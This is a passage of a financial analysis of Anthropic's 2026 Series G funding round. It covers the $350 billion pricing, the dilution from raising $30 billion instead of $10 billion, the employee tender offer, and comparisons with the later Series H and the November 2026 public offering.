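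Anthropic's later behaviour fits a company that raises money well before it has to spend it. Its operations were already generating cash when it sold the Series H shares. In November it sold about $79 billion of new shares to the public, even though it already held more than $130 billion according to its latest accounts. It also gave its underwriters an option to buy another 147 million shares, worth $12.2 billion at the offering price.

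## Why did the price stay at $350 billion, and what did the larger round cost existing shareholders?

The price probably stayed at $350 billion because Anthropic had agreed on it with the lead investors before it knew how much other investors wanted to buy. Tripling the round at that price gave new investors 7.9% of the company instead of 2.8%. By May 2026, the shares sold for the extra $20 billion were worth about $45 billion.

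The $30 billion difference between $350 billion and $380 billion is exactly the amount investors put in, so the price did not rise.

### Where the $350 billion came from

The $350 billion figure predated the round. CNBC reported a valuation of about that much in November 2025, when Microsoft and Nvidia pledged to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. The companies gave no valuation in their joint statement, and it is unclear whether CNBC's figure included the new money. In early December, the Financial Times reported a valuation above $300 billion, which is compatible with CNBC's figure but suggests that financial investors had not yet agreed to pay as much.

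If CNBC was right, the price was almost three months old by the time Anthropic announced the Series G. The business had grown in the meantime: $350 billion was about 39 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of December, but only 25 times by 12 February.

The November price may also have made a higher one awkward, though this is a guess. Anthropic counted part of Microsoft's and Nvidia's pledges in the Series G. If it had promised these two suppliers shares at a valuation of roughly $350 billion, a higher price would have meant charging other investors more than them in the same round.

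### Why not charge more?

In a private round, the company usually sets the price before looking for most of its buyers, whereas in a public offering it looks for buyers first. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported that Anthropic had expected to charge $70 to $78 a share in its November 2026 public offering, then set the price at $83 and increased the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million. It could raise both because it had not yet promised any buyer a price.

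In January 2026 Anthropic had much less freedom to raise the price. It had reportedly signed a term sheet by the 7th, and by about the 21st investors had committed more than $10 billion based on it. To charge more, Anthropic would have had to renegotiate with GIC and Coatue and then with everyone who had committed since. Any of them could have asked for better terms in return or cut their orders. Anthropic could sell more shares at the agreed price without reopening those negotiations.

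Strong demand at one price is also weak evidence of demand at a higher one. An investor who wants $1 billion of shares at a $350 billion valuation may want half as much at $450 billion, or none. The people who told reporters about excess interest were describing interest at $350 billion.

A company that sells shares at the highest price it can get may also have to sell later shares for less. When that happens, venture contracts commonly compensate earlier preferred investors at the expense of ordinary shareholders such as employees, and recent staff options can become worthless. In January, Anthropic expected to keep burning cash until 2028 and was preparing to go public, so it had reason to leave its new shareholders some room for profit. Many of them did invest again in the Series H in May, when Anthropic named Coatue and ICONIQ among the co-leads. But a company growing that fast would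 probably have kept its investors even at a higher price.

Dilution depended mainly on how much Anthropic raised, and a moderately higher price would have reduced existing shareholders' dilution only slightly. At a pre-money valuation of $400 billion, $30 billion would have bought 7.0% of the company instead of 7.9%. To raise $30 billion while giving up only the 2.8% implied by the original plan, Anthropic would have needed a pre-money valuation of $1.05 trillion.

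### How much of the company did the new investors get?

The percentage of the company that new investors own is the money raised divided by the post-money valuation. The table uses the Series G price of $259.14 a share, which implies about 1.35 billion existing shares.

| Money raised | New shares | Post-money valuation | New investors' share | What an existing 1% stake becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
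| $10 billion | 38.6 million | $360 billion | 2.8% | 0.97% |
| $20 billion | 77.2 million | $370 billion | 5.4% | 0.95% |
| $30 billion | 115.8 million | $380 billion | 7.9% | 0.92% |

These figures assume that Anthropic sold every share at the full price. Shares issued at a lower price, such as those from convertible notes, would increase the dilution unless the pre-money share count already included them. Forge Global's October listing has 128.2 million Series G shares, which would give the new holders a stake of about 8.7%, but that count may include shares sold after February.

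Issuing new shares lowers existing shareholders' percentage of the company without necessarily reducing the value of their stakes. A 1% stake was worth $3.5 billion before the round. Afterwards it was 0.92% of a company with $30 billion more in cash, still worth $3.5 billion. Existing shareholders lose value only if the company sells the new shares for less than they are worth or wastes the cash.

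Investors could avoid the dilution if they were entitled to buy into the round and could afford to, but most employees did not have that option. A holder of 1% had to buy 1% of the new shares to keep that stake, which would have cost $100 million in a $10 billion round and cost $300 million in the actual one. Coatue and GIC, which already held shares, were among the buyers.

The larger round also tripled the new investors' first claim on the proceeds of a sale or liquidation, to about $30 billion. Forge Global lists the preferred classes as ranking equally and the shares as "non-participating", so a holder takes either the original purchase price or a share of the proceeds. With the company valued at $380 billion, the risk to existing shareholders was remote, and such claims normally disappear when preferred shares convert into ordinary ones at a public offering.

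Some of the extra dilution was already planned. When the press first reported a $10 billion round, Anthropic had already arranged to take up to $15 billion more from Microsoft and Nvidia. Selling the combined $25 billion of shares at the Series G price would have given new investors 6.7% of the company. If about $10 billion of the final $30 billion came from those pledges, as press reports suggest, then only the other $10 billion of the $20 billion increase was unplanned. It added about 39 million shares, or 2.6% of the enlarged company. Anthropic was more precise about such pledges in May, when it said that the Series H included $15 billion of earlier commitments from large cloud companies.

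Compared with Anthropic's other fundraising, it is the original plan that looks unusual.

| Sale of new shares | Money raised | Valuation including the new money | New investors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| Series G as first reported | $10 billion | $360 billion | 2.8% |
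| Series G as announced | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| Public offering and private placement, November 2026 | $117.6 billion | About $1.5 trillion | About 8% |

The last row adds the two sums that Anthropic (2026) reported receiving, before fees, when the offering closed. The public offering raised $91.6 billion, including shares sold under the underwriters' option, which they used in full. A private sale to seven companies at the same price raised another $26.0 billion. The valuation comes from Krudy.

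Anthropic has usually sold between 6% and 8% of itself in each round, and the final Series G was similar to the Series F in this respect. This pattern is consistent with $10 billion having been a cautious opening figure, although Anthropic may have meant to sell less this time because investors were already paying so much more per share.

### Did Anthropic's value double?

Press reports said the valuation had nearly doubled or more than doubled since the Series F, depending on which pre-money and post-money figures they compared. *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026) compared $380 billion with $183 billion and described "more than a doubling of the company's value" in five months.

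All of these overstate the gain for someone who already owned shares. The share price rose 84%, from $140.97 in the Series F to $259.14 in the Series G.

Anthropic's valuation rose 91%, from $183 billion after the Series F to $350 billion before the Series G cash was added, but its share price rose only 84% because the company's value was spread over more shares. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 1.30 billion shares after the Series F and 1.35 billion before the Series G. The extra 4% may have come from stock set aside for employees or from convertible notes.

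### The employee share sale

The tender offer that Bloomberg Law reported on 4 February opened later that month at a valuation of about $350 billion. Gülen, citing a Bloomberg report of 23 February, wrote that former employees could also take part and that the total could reach $5 billion to $6 billion. That was still the plan, and the final amount depended on how many people were eligible. Employees who expected the price to rise also had a reason to sell less than the offer allowed.

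The offer's $350 billion valuation probably gave employees the same price per share as the Series G, even though Anthropic had announced a $380 billion valuation eleven days earlier. Gülen wrote that the offer matched the round's pre-money valuation, so employees would have received $259.14 a share, as the company did. If the $350 billion had instead included the new shares, the price would have been about $239. Paying employees the full Series G price would have been generous, because they usually hold ordinary shares, or options on them, without the protections of preferred stock.

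Employees' sales did not dilute anyone, because the shares already existed. At $259.14 per share, $5 billion to $6 billion of stock is 19 million to 23 million shares, or at most 1.6% of the company.

For the sellers, the unchanged price mattered far more than dilution. A 20% higher price would have brought them another $1 billion to $1.2 billion in a sale of that size. If they sold the full amount, the shares they gave up were worth between $11 billion and $14 billion three months later. Some would have sold anyway, to buy a house or because nearly everything they owned was in one company's stock.

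### How cheap was February's price?

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (15 April 2026) reported several offers at about $800 billion or higher, which Anthropic had so far resisted. On 28 May, Anthropic announced a $65 billion Series H at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which makes the pre-money valuation $900 billion. Forge Global lists the Series H price as $589.01 a share, 2.3 times the February price.

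Investors bought about 77 million shares with the extra $20 billion in the Series G. At the May price, Anthropic could have sold those shares for about $45 billion, or raised the same $20 billion by selling only 34 million. The difference of 43 million shares was about 2.6% of the company after the Series H. In hindsight, selling early cost existing shareholders roughly $25 billion.

Nobody could have known the May price in February. Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew from $14 billion when it announced the Series G to more than $47 billion in May, well beyond the company's own forecasts. That run rate more than tripled while the share price rose 2.3 times, so Series H investors paid about $19 of pre-money valuation per dollar of run-rate revenue, down from $25 in February. By that measure, the Series G was not cheap when Anthropic sold it. The shares turned out to be a bargain because the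 business then grew so quickly. If growth had stalled, or investors had lost their appetite for AI companies, existing shareholders would have been glad of the extra $20 billion.

The May price may also have depended partly on the money raised in February. Existing shareholders recovered the cost of the larger round if having the extra $20 billion made Anthropic worth $25 billion more by May, not counting the cash itself. That $25 billion is less than 3% of the $900 billion pre-money valuation.

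It is hard to tell whether it had even that much effect. Anthropic still held nearly all the money it had ever raised at the end of June, so spending does not explain the higher price. More plausibly, the cash made Anthropic a more credible customer. In the weeks before the Series H, it signed agreements for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, along with access to SpaceX's data centres. But Amazon and Google were already large shareholders who knew the company well, and they might have signed even if Anthropic had had $20 billion less.

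The $30 billion may also have helped Anthropic turn down offers at an $800 billion valuation in April and sell shares at $900 billion six weeks later. A company short of money might have taken the first offer. But Anthropic could have paid its bills in the first half of the year without the extra $20 billion, so it would not have urgently needed money.

The $25 billion went to the people who bought the extra shares, many of whom already held shares from the Series F. Existing shareholders who bought at least enough to keep their percentage lost nothing overall from the low price. Founders, employees and early backers who bought no new shares bore the cost, although their shares had also more than doubled in price by May.
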